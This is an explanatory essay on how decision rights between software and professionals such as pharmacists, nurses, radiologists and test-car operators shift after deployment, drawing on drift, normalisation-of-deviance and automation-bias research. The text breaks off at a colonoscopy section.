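# How authority shifts between software and professionals after deployment in medicine and industry

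## What is an authority boundary between software and a professional?

An authority boundary is the division of decision rights between software and the professionals who work with it. A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out, veto or set the rules for a given kind of decision. When hospitals, airlines and factories install software that recommends, warns, blocks or acts, someone has to settle what it may do alone and what a physician, pilot or plant operator must decide. The division has often changed two years later. Habits form, staff find shortcuts, vendors ship updates and managers cut posts, and the boundary can move without a decision by anyone entitled to move it.

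Three professions and several programs usually handle a hospital medication order before the drug reaches the patient, so it illustrates the parts of an authority boundary well.

### One medication order

Suppose a physician in a large US hospital wants a patient to receive heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, as a continuous infusion into a vein. She enters the order in the hospital's electronic record. She has the right to propose the treatment, and her signature approves it. Software already has some influence, because the order form offers common doses and the hospital has built ready-made sets of orders for particular diagnoses. Shermock, Shermock and Schepel (2023), in *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, traced this process in US hospitals and Helsinki University Hospital.

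Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, recommendations or predictions. When a physician orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's age, kidney function and other drugs. The physician can usually override a warning, which means rejecting the software's output through a route the software provides. If the hospital has made a rule mandatory, the software can veto the order. The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals, gives US hospitals an outside reason to keep these checks running. To meet the standard in its *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025), prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders through a system with decision support, and the hospital must pass a test of the system's warnings.

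A pharmacist reviews the order next. In the US this normally happens before anyone gives the drug, and nurses cannot take routine medicines from the ward's dispensing cabinet until the pharmacist has verified the order. The pharmacist can hold the order but cannot rewrite it alone. *Quality improvement for parenteral nutrition in hospital* describes this usual split in a Canadian hospital system, where the pharmacist may propose a change to an intravenous feed, but the prescriber must approve it before the pharmacy makes up the bag. In most of Finland, pharmacists check only some orders, on weekdays, and often after the nurse has given the dose. In Helsinki, a new record system has only recently made it possible to check orders in advance. Pharmacists' rights can differ considerably even between hospitals that use similar software.

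A drug-dispensing cabinet carries out a decision by unlocking a drawer. For urgent drugs such as antidotes, a nurse can use an override to open the drawer before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. Someone has to decide which drugs belong on the override list. ISMP Canada, a medication safety institute, recommended in *Safe Medication Practices* (2007) that a multidisciplinary group review and approve the list.

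At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm the patient, drug, dose, time and route. She carries out the order but also has a say in whether it goes ahead. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and its *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) reprints accreditation standards that require the person giving a drug to check for contraindications and take unresolved concerns to the prescriber or other staff. DERS, or dose error reduction software, is the part of an infusion pump that compares the programmed dose with limits in a drug library. If the nurse programs an unusual heparin rate, the pump may show a soft stop, a warning she can dismiss by confirming the entry. A rate beyond the outer limit triggers a hard stop, a block she cannot dismiss alone, though she can still leave the drug library and run the pump as a basic infusion without those limits. People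 away from the bedside and the physician's office set the limits. The Joint Commission suggests that hospital leaders make a multidisciplinary team or a department such as the pharmacy and therapeutics committee responsible for the library.

### Who sets the rules

The right to set the rules can matter more than all the individual vetoes together, but it is easy to overlook because nobody exercises it in front of the patient. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that rule-based software flagged during 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software sorts problems into three levels. A reminder only notifies the physician. After a warning, the physician must revise the prescription or record a reason for keeping it. At the mandatory level, the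 prescription does not go out unless the physician revises it. The hospital stopped 1% of flagged prescriptions at the reminder level, 54% at the warning level and 97% at the mandatory level. Different problems go to different levels, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the mix of cases alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

When a pharmacist is online, a warning-level prescription with a recorded reason goes to that pharmacist. If the pharmacist approves, or does not respond within 30 seconds, the system issues it. If the pharmacist refuses, the physician can still insist by recording another reason, so the pharmacist's power is weaker than a veto. Physicians rejected 60 of 220 refusals, and 58 of those 60 prescriptions were issued.

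The same pharmacists got many more prescriptions stopped by changing a rule than by reviewing prescriptions individually. In April 2024 they revised the dosage limits for mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, in children aged 3 to 11. The software had been flagging two to four mometasone doses a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year the hospital stopped 15,113 prescriptions for that one problem, compared with 243 among all those that pharmacists reviewed individually. Physicians had revised most of the stopped prescriptions, so these numbers measure corrections, not how much harm the corrections averted. Still, asking only "who can say no?" at this hospital would miss most of the pharmacists' influence.

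### Functions and levels of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines well before hospitals bought such systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a designer can automate:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing a decision or action
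4. carrying the action out

Each function can have its own level of automation. The familiar scale, which goes back to work by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 the computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human.

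Different parts of the heparin order are automated to different levels. The record collects laboratory results with little help, the warning system analyses them, and the pump, once started, delivers the drug by itself. The choice of treatment stays near the bottom of the scale. If a hospital calls the whole arrangement "decision support", it hides these differences. The Shanghai system's 30-second rule has the form of level 6, but the prescription that goes ahead is the physician's choice, not the software's.

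FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform, and it lists levels of automation from high to low. A single scale implies that a larger role for the machine always means a smaller one for the person, which need not be true in practice. Replying to the human factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match observations there. That is a serious objection to using the levels to predict behavior, but they remain useful for describing what a designer intended.

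In industrial scheduling, which allocates machines and time to jobs, software can bind people while appearing only to help. In *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's output is binding when it fixes or removes choices and no later component on the normal route can restore or replace them. A model that suggests a starting schedule is not binding if an optimiser can overwrite the suggestion, but one that discards alternatives before the optimiser starts searching can be, even though it writes no part of the schedule. Liu and colleagues call this technical authority and distinguish it from organisational decision rights, which cover who in the firm may specify, release or interrupt the schedule. A planner may have the full right to approve a schedule but see only the options the model kept.

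### Formal and real authority

Economists have described the same gap between people in firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, defined formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal holds the right to decide, and an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the agent, but whether she does depends on what she knows.

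In the model the principal learns the value of the projects with probability E, and the agent learns it with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts the agent's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how well their interests agree. Learning costs her effort, g(E). Her expected payoff is

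E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If the principal informs herself 10% of the time and the agent is informed 90% of the time, the agent effectively settles 81% of the decisions without a formal right to settle any. The principal has good reason to accept the agent's proposal when she has no information of her own, because she risks choosing something worse if she departs from it.

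The formula also gives the value of checking a little more, which is B(1 − αe) before subtracting the effort. This is 0.19B when α and e are both 0.9, and about 0.02B when both are 0.99. The better the agent, the less the principal gains from checking, and a busy principal will check less. Aghion and Tirole write that overload and urgency also shift real authority downwards. One of their examples is the external member of a thesis jury who gets involved only once the thesis is finished, and by then usually has to accept it.

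Their agent is a person with interests and a career, which software lacks, so only part of the model applies. One of their main arguments for delegating formal authority is that it encourages the agent to show initiative, which has no obvious counterpart in a dose-checking program. (Its vendor may have interests of its own, but that is a different problem.) The part about information does apply, since a reviewer who knows only what the software displays is in much the same position as the uninformed principal.

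Chinese regulations have made pharmacists primarily responsible for prescription review since 2018, yet pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, or 1.1%. The hospital's workflow sends them only warning-level cases, but even of those they reviewed only about 2%. In 295 of the 1,384 cases, the 30 seconds ran out. Physicians and the rule set therefore held most of the real authority over individual prescriptions.

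### Five places that record a boundary

Anyone who wants to know where a boundary lies has to look in five places, and different people write each of them.

Law and licensing determine who may prescribe, dispense or operate, and who is responsible for the result. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for doctors in England and Wales, where professional regulators set the conditions of entry, each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, and liability follows the professional's position. For software, the manufacturer declares the product's intended use, which covers what it does, for which patients and for which users. A program that advises a pharmacist is formally a different product from one that releases drugs unaided.

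Within a hospital or plant, the organisation's policy divides the work between software and professionals. Software settings then put a division into effect, whether or not it matches the policy. A poster from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee shows how detailed these settings can be. It describes rules for auto-verification, in which the software clears an order without a pharmacist. The software always auto-verifies certain orders, including imaging contrast agents, infant formula and unchanged dialysis orders. For adult and psychiatric inpatients, it does not auto-verify systemic antibiotics or any order that has set off a high-importance warning.

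Working practice is the hardest to inspect. Morgan and colleagues borrow political economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and that may not be written down. For example, a new nurse learns from colleagues which pump warnings they take seriously.

Erosion begins when these five conflict, and US auto-verification shows how easily they can. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, an answer to a question from hospitals, requires a pharmacist to review all medication orders with limited exceptions, and rules out auto-verifying selected drugs as a blanket practice. The exceptions cover urgent cases and cases where a practitioner personally controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification*, the share of hospitals using an auto-verification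 tool rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023, with no industry-wide guideline for the practice. These figures include every hospital that uses the tool, and many may use it only within the exceptions. Whether a given hospital does so depends on settings like Vanderbilt's, which few people outside the pharmacy and the IT department read.

Infusion pumps have a similar gap. The Joint Commission urges hospitals to make it expected practice to use the pumps' dose-checking software, but says that none of its standards requires this. Nurses who routinely run pumps outside the drug library may be breaking hospital policy or only going against what the hospital's pharmacists want, depending on the hospital's written rules.

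### What counts as erosion

Erosion is a lasting change in who decides in practice, made without the approval of anyone entitled to change it. A nurse who overrides the cabinet once to treat a patient who has stopped breathing has not caused erosion. But if nurses on the ward start overriding it every morning because verification is slow, and no committee has agreed to this, the pharmacist no longer gets to check first, even though the policy still grants that right.

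An authorised transfer can move just as much authority, but a body entitled to make the change does so openly. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) describes one at Providence Portland Medical Center in Oregon. After the hospital introduced its electronic record, most emergency department orders bypassed the pharmacist, and only a short list of high-risk drugs needed verification first. In August 2024 the hospital returned authority to pharmacists by changing its policy to require their review of nearly all drugs before dispensing. A transfer from people to software can be equally proper, for instance after a staged pilot.

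The 30-second limit in Shanghai is a harder case because the answer depends on who chose it and why. If a body entitled to set the limit did so knowing how seldom pharmacists would step in, the boundary has not eroded, though some people may think it unwise. If a programmer chose the number to keep the queue moving, the boundary has eroded, even though the screens and statistics would look exactly the same. It also doesn't settle such cases if managers notice a practice and say nothing, because no one is then answerable for the new division of authority.

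Erosion of the boundary also differs from a decline in a model's accuracy, and either can happen without the other. A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may become less accurate as the hospital's patients change, but the boundary has not moved if physicians still examine every patient themselves. If physicians stop examining the patients the program marks as safe, the boundary has eroded, even if the program is as accurate as before or more so. When both happen, physicians are less likely to notice the decline in accuracy because they have stopped checking.

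The boundary can erode in two directions. In one, software ends up making decisions meant for people, who keep their formal right to decide but use it less. For example, a pharmacist might approve anything that carries no warning, or a physician might accept the suggested dose because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it.

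In the other, people disable or avoid checks that software was meant to enforce, often by using a route that the designers provided for emergencies. Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets* describes how a nurse, Ms. Vaught, wanted the sedative Versed and typed "VE" into a cabinet that listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When no Versed came out, she triggered an override that opened a larger selection, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, a paralysing drug. One mistaken override does not prove erosion. An investigator would also need to know how often nurses on that ward used the override for drugs that were not urgent, and whether anyone with the authority to permit this had done so.

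## Why do rules that were enforced at first weaken with use?

In 2004 the chief anaesthetist at a French military teaching hospital introduced a rule that whoever saw a patient the day before an operation had to write down the planned drugs and the plan for keeping the airway open, because a different anaesthetist might be on duty the next morning. All the staff signed the new protocol, without knowing that two colleagues would count how many of the required items each patient's file contained. Before the rule, the average was 62%. It rose to 78% in the first two weeks and had hardly changed after six months, but by the end of the year most of the gain had gone. The rule was still in force, but nobody had reminded the staff of it. Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, note that the decline seems to have begun with senior staff.

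Safety researchers have several explanations for this kind of decline. Most of them were thinking of accidents and procedures, not software, but their explanations also apply to authority boundaries, which last only as long as people follow the rules behind them.

### Pressure towards the limit of safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement inside a space with three limits. Beyond the first the firm fails economically, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom in how they do the job, and they experiment. Rasmussen compared their small variations to the random motion of gas molecules.

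Workers discover which methods take less effort, and managers give them reasons to prefer the cheaper ones. Both pressures move work away from the limits on cost and workload and towards the limit of what is safe. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while someone keeps them up.

People may not notice how far they have moved, because hazardous systems usually have several defences and breaching one of them has no visible effect. In the heparin order, if a pharmacist approves a wrong dose without really looking, the pump's limits or the nurse may still catch it. She therefore gets no sign that she has become careless. Whether she can safely check less depends on whether the nurses still use the pump's drug library, which she cannot see from the pharmacy. Rasmussen concluded that such layered defences are likely to degenerate over time where cost pressure dominates.

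One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in different parts of the business had set passenger numbers, cargo loads, schedules and crew working patterns, each economising in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect on the ship. Rasmussen thought that an ordinary variation in one person's behaviour then triggered the accident, and that something else would have triggered it later if that hadn't. That claim is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without the first trigger.

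### When success changes the standard

Rasmussen described workers moving away from a fixed standard, while Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) described how the standard itself can change.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that keep hot gas inside the boosters. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but managers overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C). Vaughan, a sociologist, at first took this for a typical case of misconduct. She then found in the archives that NASA had a clear decision procedure and consistently followed it, she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

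On shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, the O-rings suffered more damage than their designers expected, but the shuttle returned each time. According to Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, engineers and managers used the formal review before the next flight to reinterpret the damage as something they understood and could tolerate. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Schedule and budget pressure contributed, mainly because trade-offs between cost and safety had become too routine to look like deviance. Poor communication between layers of the organisation, which she called structural secrecy, made the problem worse.

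Vaughan's case doesn't fit the definition of erosion neatly. The people entitled to approve each launch did so on the record, but according to Fox's reading of her in *Normalisation, Drift and Inversion*, nobody ever formally decided to accept the deviance. A hospital committee could do the same if it kept minutes of every meeting but loosened a dose warning slightly each year because no patient had come to harm.

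Many people regard the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 as confirmation of Vaughan's account. NASA had come to treat foam striking the wing as normal, much as it had treated O-ring damage, and the accident board's report echoed her findings. But NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan largely wrote the relevant chapter of that report, so the report is not an independent test.

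### Groups that lose track of each other

In April 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributed the accident to what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, sets out his account in four stages:

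1. Designers write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others.
2. Units follow the rules on ordinary days and find much of the procedure unnecessary.
3. Each unit adapts its practice to local conditions. This works well, so nothing pushes anyone to change back.
4. An unusual situation makes the units depend on each other again. Each assumes that the others still follow the written procedure, although it has stopped doing so itself.

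Snook's main addition is the false assumption that other people are still following the rule. Because of it, a shortcut that is harmless to the people who take it can endanger someone elsewhere. A nurse who uses an override to get a drug from the cabinet knows that no pharmacist has seen the order, but a colleague who takes over the patient may assume that one has.

In the shootdown, at least part of the gap between procedure and practice came from changes that someone had approved. The helicopters entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had searched it for hostile aircraft, which the written order forbade. But *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, points out that the helicopters had an official exception because they flew there so often, and that nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters,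 and the operation's commander testified that he had been told this was a safety measure. An authorised change can be as dangerous as drift if the people who rely on the old rule never hear about it.

### How violations become routine in health care

Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006), in *Violations and migrations in health care*, adapted Rasmussen's model to hospitals. They define a violation as a deliberate departure from standard procedure, and describe how it first appears, then stabilises, and then either recedes or progresses to harm. Churruca and colleagues use Amalberti's phrase "normal illegal" for the stable stage, when staff tolerate the violation and work pressure may even require it. Managers often go along with it because most violations have limited consequences and help staff get more done.

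Amalberti and colleagues also argue that frequent violations can be a sign of a safe system, since people can only violate rules and defences that exist. In very safe systems, violations may even outnumber errors. If that is right, a raw count of violations is a poor measure of danger. They think organisations cannot eliminate violations but can manage them by relaxing some constraints, having colleagues check one another and restraining dangerous individuals.

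Amalberti's group also ran the study on the French ward, and much of what they found fits their model. At 12 months, compliance was worse for Monday operations, which a single anaesthetist had to prepare on Sunday while also handling all the emergencies. One senior doctor who had complied at first stopped, and others may have followed him. But this was one small ward, studied by people testing their own theory, and the rule concerned paperwork with no proven benefit to patients. Staff may well follow a rule for longer if they think it protects someone.

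### Local adaptation or pressure from above

The accounts overlap, but they lead to different expectations about what an observer would see before any accident.

| Account | What mainly moves practice | What to expect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Cost pressure and the search for less effort | Several defences weaken together, fastest where money or time is short |
| Vaughan | Successes that people read as proof of safety | Accepted limits loosen step by step, with the paperwork in order |
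| Snook | Rules that fit ordinary days badly | Each group works smoothly but has outdated beliefs about the others |
| Amalberti and colleagues | Gains in output and satisfaction that superiors tolerate | Most of a group breaks the rule openly |

Rasmussen and Snook disagree most clearly about the role of managers. If cost pressure is the main cause, as Rasmussen argues, a well-staffed pharmacy should keep its checks for longer. On Snook's account, even a well-staffed pharmacy would drop them, because rules written for the worst case seem pointless on most days. The evidence from the French ward is consistent with both accounts. Sunday staffing was thin, as Rasmussen would expect, but one anaesthetist also said he had never seen what the rule added, as Snook would expect.

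Snook's and Rasmussen's accounts also lead to different remedies. A manager persuaded by Snook would write fewer procedures that make groups depend on each other unnecessarily. Rasmussen wanted organisations to show people where the limit of safe operation lies and let them practise working near it. He distrusted wider safety margins because he expected people to adapt and use them up.

### What 500 uneventful shortcuts prove

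In all four accounts people can depart from a rule many times without seeing any harm. A small calculation shows how misleading that experience can be. Suppose that skipping a certain check leads to harm once in 2,000 times, and that each occasion is independent of the others. The probability that a nurse skips it 500 times without harming anyone is

(1 − 1/2000)^500 ≈ 0.78

If skipping a check harms one patient in 2,000, nearly four in five nurses who skip it 500 times will see no harm, and the shortcut will seem safe to them. But a nurse who initially thought the shortcut was equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm at that rate should become only 56% confident that it is harmless after 500 clean results. At that rate of harm, she would have to skip the check about 6,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

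The hospital can learn that skipping the check is harmful more easily than a single nurse can. If 20 nurses each skip it 500 times, the hospital should expect about five harmed patients, and the chance of none is below 1%. Most of the nurses would still have seen nothing go wrong. Someone would have to connect the five cases with the missing check, which is difficult when the patients were already ill.

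The risk may not stay at one in 2,000 either. Suppose one order in 100 contains a dangerous error and the next person in line misses one such error in 20, which gives the one in 2,000. If that person also stops checking, the risk rises to one in 100, and the earlier clean record can't be used to estimate the new risk. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes the same point about an industry with very few serious accidents: "The absence of accidents does not mean the absence of risk."

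### The hindsight objection

Critics reply that people recognise drift only after an accident. Much of their argument comes from Rasmussen himself, who wrote that rules are practically never followed to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. After an accident, he argued, an investigator can therefore easily find someone who broke one. Leveson and colleagues report that official investigators identified more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown. Probably nobody would have listed them if the helicopters had landed safely. *Fallibility Realised is Not Drift into Failure*, a polemical blog post, argues that the language of drift rests on hindsight. Even Bisbey, who takes practical drift seriously, conceded that researchers had so far studied it only in response to accidents. Such studies leave out organisations that departed just as far from their procedures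 and never had an accident.

The same adaptations also keep work going. Churruca and colleagues consider everyday adjustments in hospitals mostly beneficial. *The dark knights*, a study of aviation, cites emergencies such as US Airways 1549, the airliner that landed on the Hudson River, where crews had to improvise because no training covered their situation. It warns that ignoring the adaptations that frontline work needs can increase risk.

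The evidence answers part of the objection. The French researchers chose their rule and measure in advance, with no accident to prompt them, and then watched compliance fall. In the Challenger case, the engineers had set their expectations for the O-rings before the flights that exceeded them, so Vaughan could identify a deviation without hindsight. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey on giving medicines at two highly regarded children's hospitals. Staff at both reported similar levels of violations, with more in emergencies than in routine work.

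That survey also supports the critics, because if violations are common at good hospitals, finding some after an accident explains very little. On the French ward, none of the recorded adverse events was related to the neglected rule. There is fairly good evidence that compliance can fade, but the evidence that this causes accidents comes mostly from cases where an accident had occurred.

Telling harmful drift from useful adaptation requires examining cases in which nothing went wrong. A hospital could take a random sample of orders that skipped a check, carry out the check afterwards, and count the errors it would have caught and how many of those errors later checks missed. This takes far fewer cases than waiting for harm. If one in 100 of these orders contains a dangerous error, reviewing 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If errors were rare and later checks still caught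 them, that would suggest staff know when the check is unnecessary. If later checks missed errors, or a shortcut that began in emergencies had spread to quiet periods, that would suggest harmful drift.

A shortcut that passes this test may still have weakened the boundary. *How Organizations Slowly Change Over Time*, from the Schulich School of Business, quotes Professor Voronov's view that drift changes the practices people associate with a role. A good safety record doesn't settle whether the hospital should change the rule openly or restore the check.

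## Does a human veto stay real when the software is usually right?

A pharmacist who glances at every order and approves it still has the right to refuse, but if she lets through errors she would once have stopped, she has lost some of her real authority.

A professional who rarely refuses the software's recommendations may have stopped checking them, or the software may have improved, so you can't tell from her refusal rate alone whether her veto is still real. To stop a wrong recommendation, she has to check the case, recognise the error and trust her own judgement enough to act. If she manages each step 90% of the time, she stops about 73% of the errors. If each figure falls to 70%, she stops about 34%.

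Reduced checking affects the first step, loss of skill affects the second, and automation bias affects the third. Lack of time can affect all three. These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies, because extra staff won't restore a lost skill and practice won't help a reviewer who has ten seconds per case.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described much of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must monitor the system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

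An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators made a step change in a process with as few actions as possible, moving the output smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner when the system fails, which is also when the process is most likely to be in an unusual state.

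Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. She also noted that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned the work by doing it manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

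### When it makes sense to defer

Following the software is often sensible. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the software is right 99% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 10.8% of cases:

- software right, reviewer wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9%
- software wrong, reviewer right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.9%

Suppose the software is right in 99% of yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. The software alone will be right in 9.9% of cases and the reviewer alone in 0.9%, so the software is right in about 92% of their disagreements. A reviewer who always insisted on her own answer would make ten times as many errors as one who always deferred. Her veto is useful only if she can recognize the cases where she is right and the software is wrong, for instance because she has examined the patient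 and the software has not. Automation bias means deferring even when she has such evidence.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, which is checking an automated system less than one should. They traced both to attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention, and it affects experts as well as novices. Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software gave no warning. They concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

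*Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) applies this account to medicine and describes complacency as partly learned carelessness. If a reviewer's checks keep confirming the software's output, she learns to see checking as wasted effort.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast X-rays. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

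| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical products. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can be swayed, but it doesn't show how often this happens in daily screening.

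In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated the cases that the AI wrongly flagged as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With so few readings per group, this is weak evidence that expertise fully protects readers from being misled by the AI.

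Software can also mislead professionals by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, Sánchez reports, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed readers looking at these cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that they checked less, and many may never have looked properly at the cancer they missed. The researchers chose cases with many AI errors, so again the size of the effect may not carry over to practice.

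People may not notice when software sways their judgement. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' overall accuracy, but nearly half of the errors they still made with its help were associated with automation bias. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them. Reviewers' own accounts are therefore a poor test of whether they still exercise independent judgement.

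Changing an answer after seeing the software's output doesn't prove bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a grade, roughly as many said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A trainee who looks at the image again and changes her mind has made use of the software, but one who only becomes surer of her first reading may gain nothing from it and be less likely to look again.

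The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second human reviewer who sees the first one's verdict could be swayed just as easily.

### The test car in Tempe

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) published its investigation of the accident as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

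The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered an imminent collision, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before taking emergency action, to limit reactions to false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, looked up about a second before impact and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it.

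The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or lessen the impact, and they called the Uber operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. They also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely reviewing the available video of operators at work. Uber had also had the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off while Uber's software was driving.

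The operator could have overruled the software at any moment by braking or steering, but this veto depended on her attention. Bainbridge had warned about that dependence 35 years earlier. One crash can't show how often other operators looked away, but the investigators' criticism of Uber's oversight suggests they did not blame her alone.

### Too little time to say no

Even an alert and skilled reviewer can fail if she has too little time to act. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling. If the Tempe operator had been watching the road but had waited for the software's alert before acting, she would have had a fifth of a second to respond.

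In an office or pharmacy, the shortage of time builds up over a shift. Suppose a pharmacist has eight hours for 300 orders, or 96 seconds each, and a proper review takes four minutes. She can review 120 orders properly and has to approve the other 180 without a proper review. She will sensibly spend her time on the orders the software flags, but then nobody looks for the errors it misses. This happens even if she is neither biased nor careless. The 30-second limit in Shanghai had a similar effect on some prescriptions, and insurers' doctors have reportedly signed off refusals in seconds.

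The complexity of the software can also make a generous time limit too short. Janhonen and colleagues argue that if no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time, the product is making the decision, even if the vendor markets it as decision support. This may go too far, since a clinician can sometimes reject a conclusion without retracing how the software reached it. If a discharge program recommends sending a patient home to stairs he can't climb, a nurse who knows about the stairs can object without understanding the program. But where the software's reasoning is the only evidence available, a reviewer who can't follow it has little basis for a veto.

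### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

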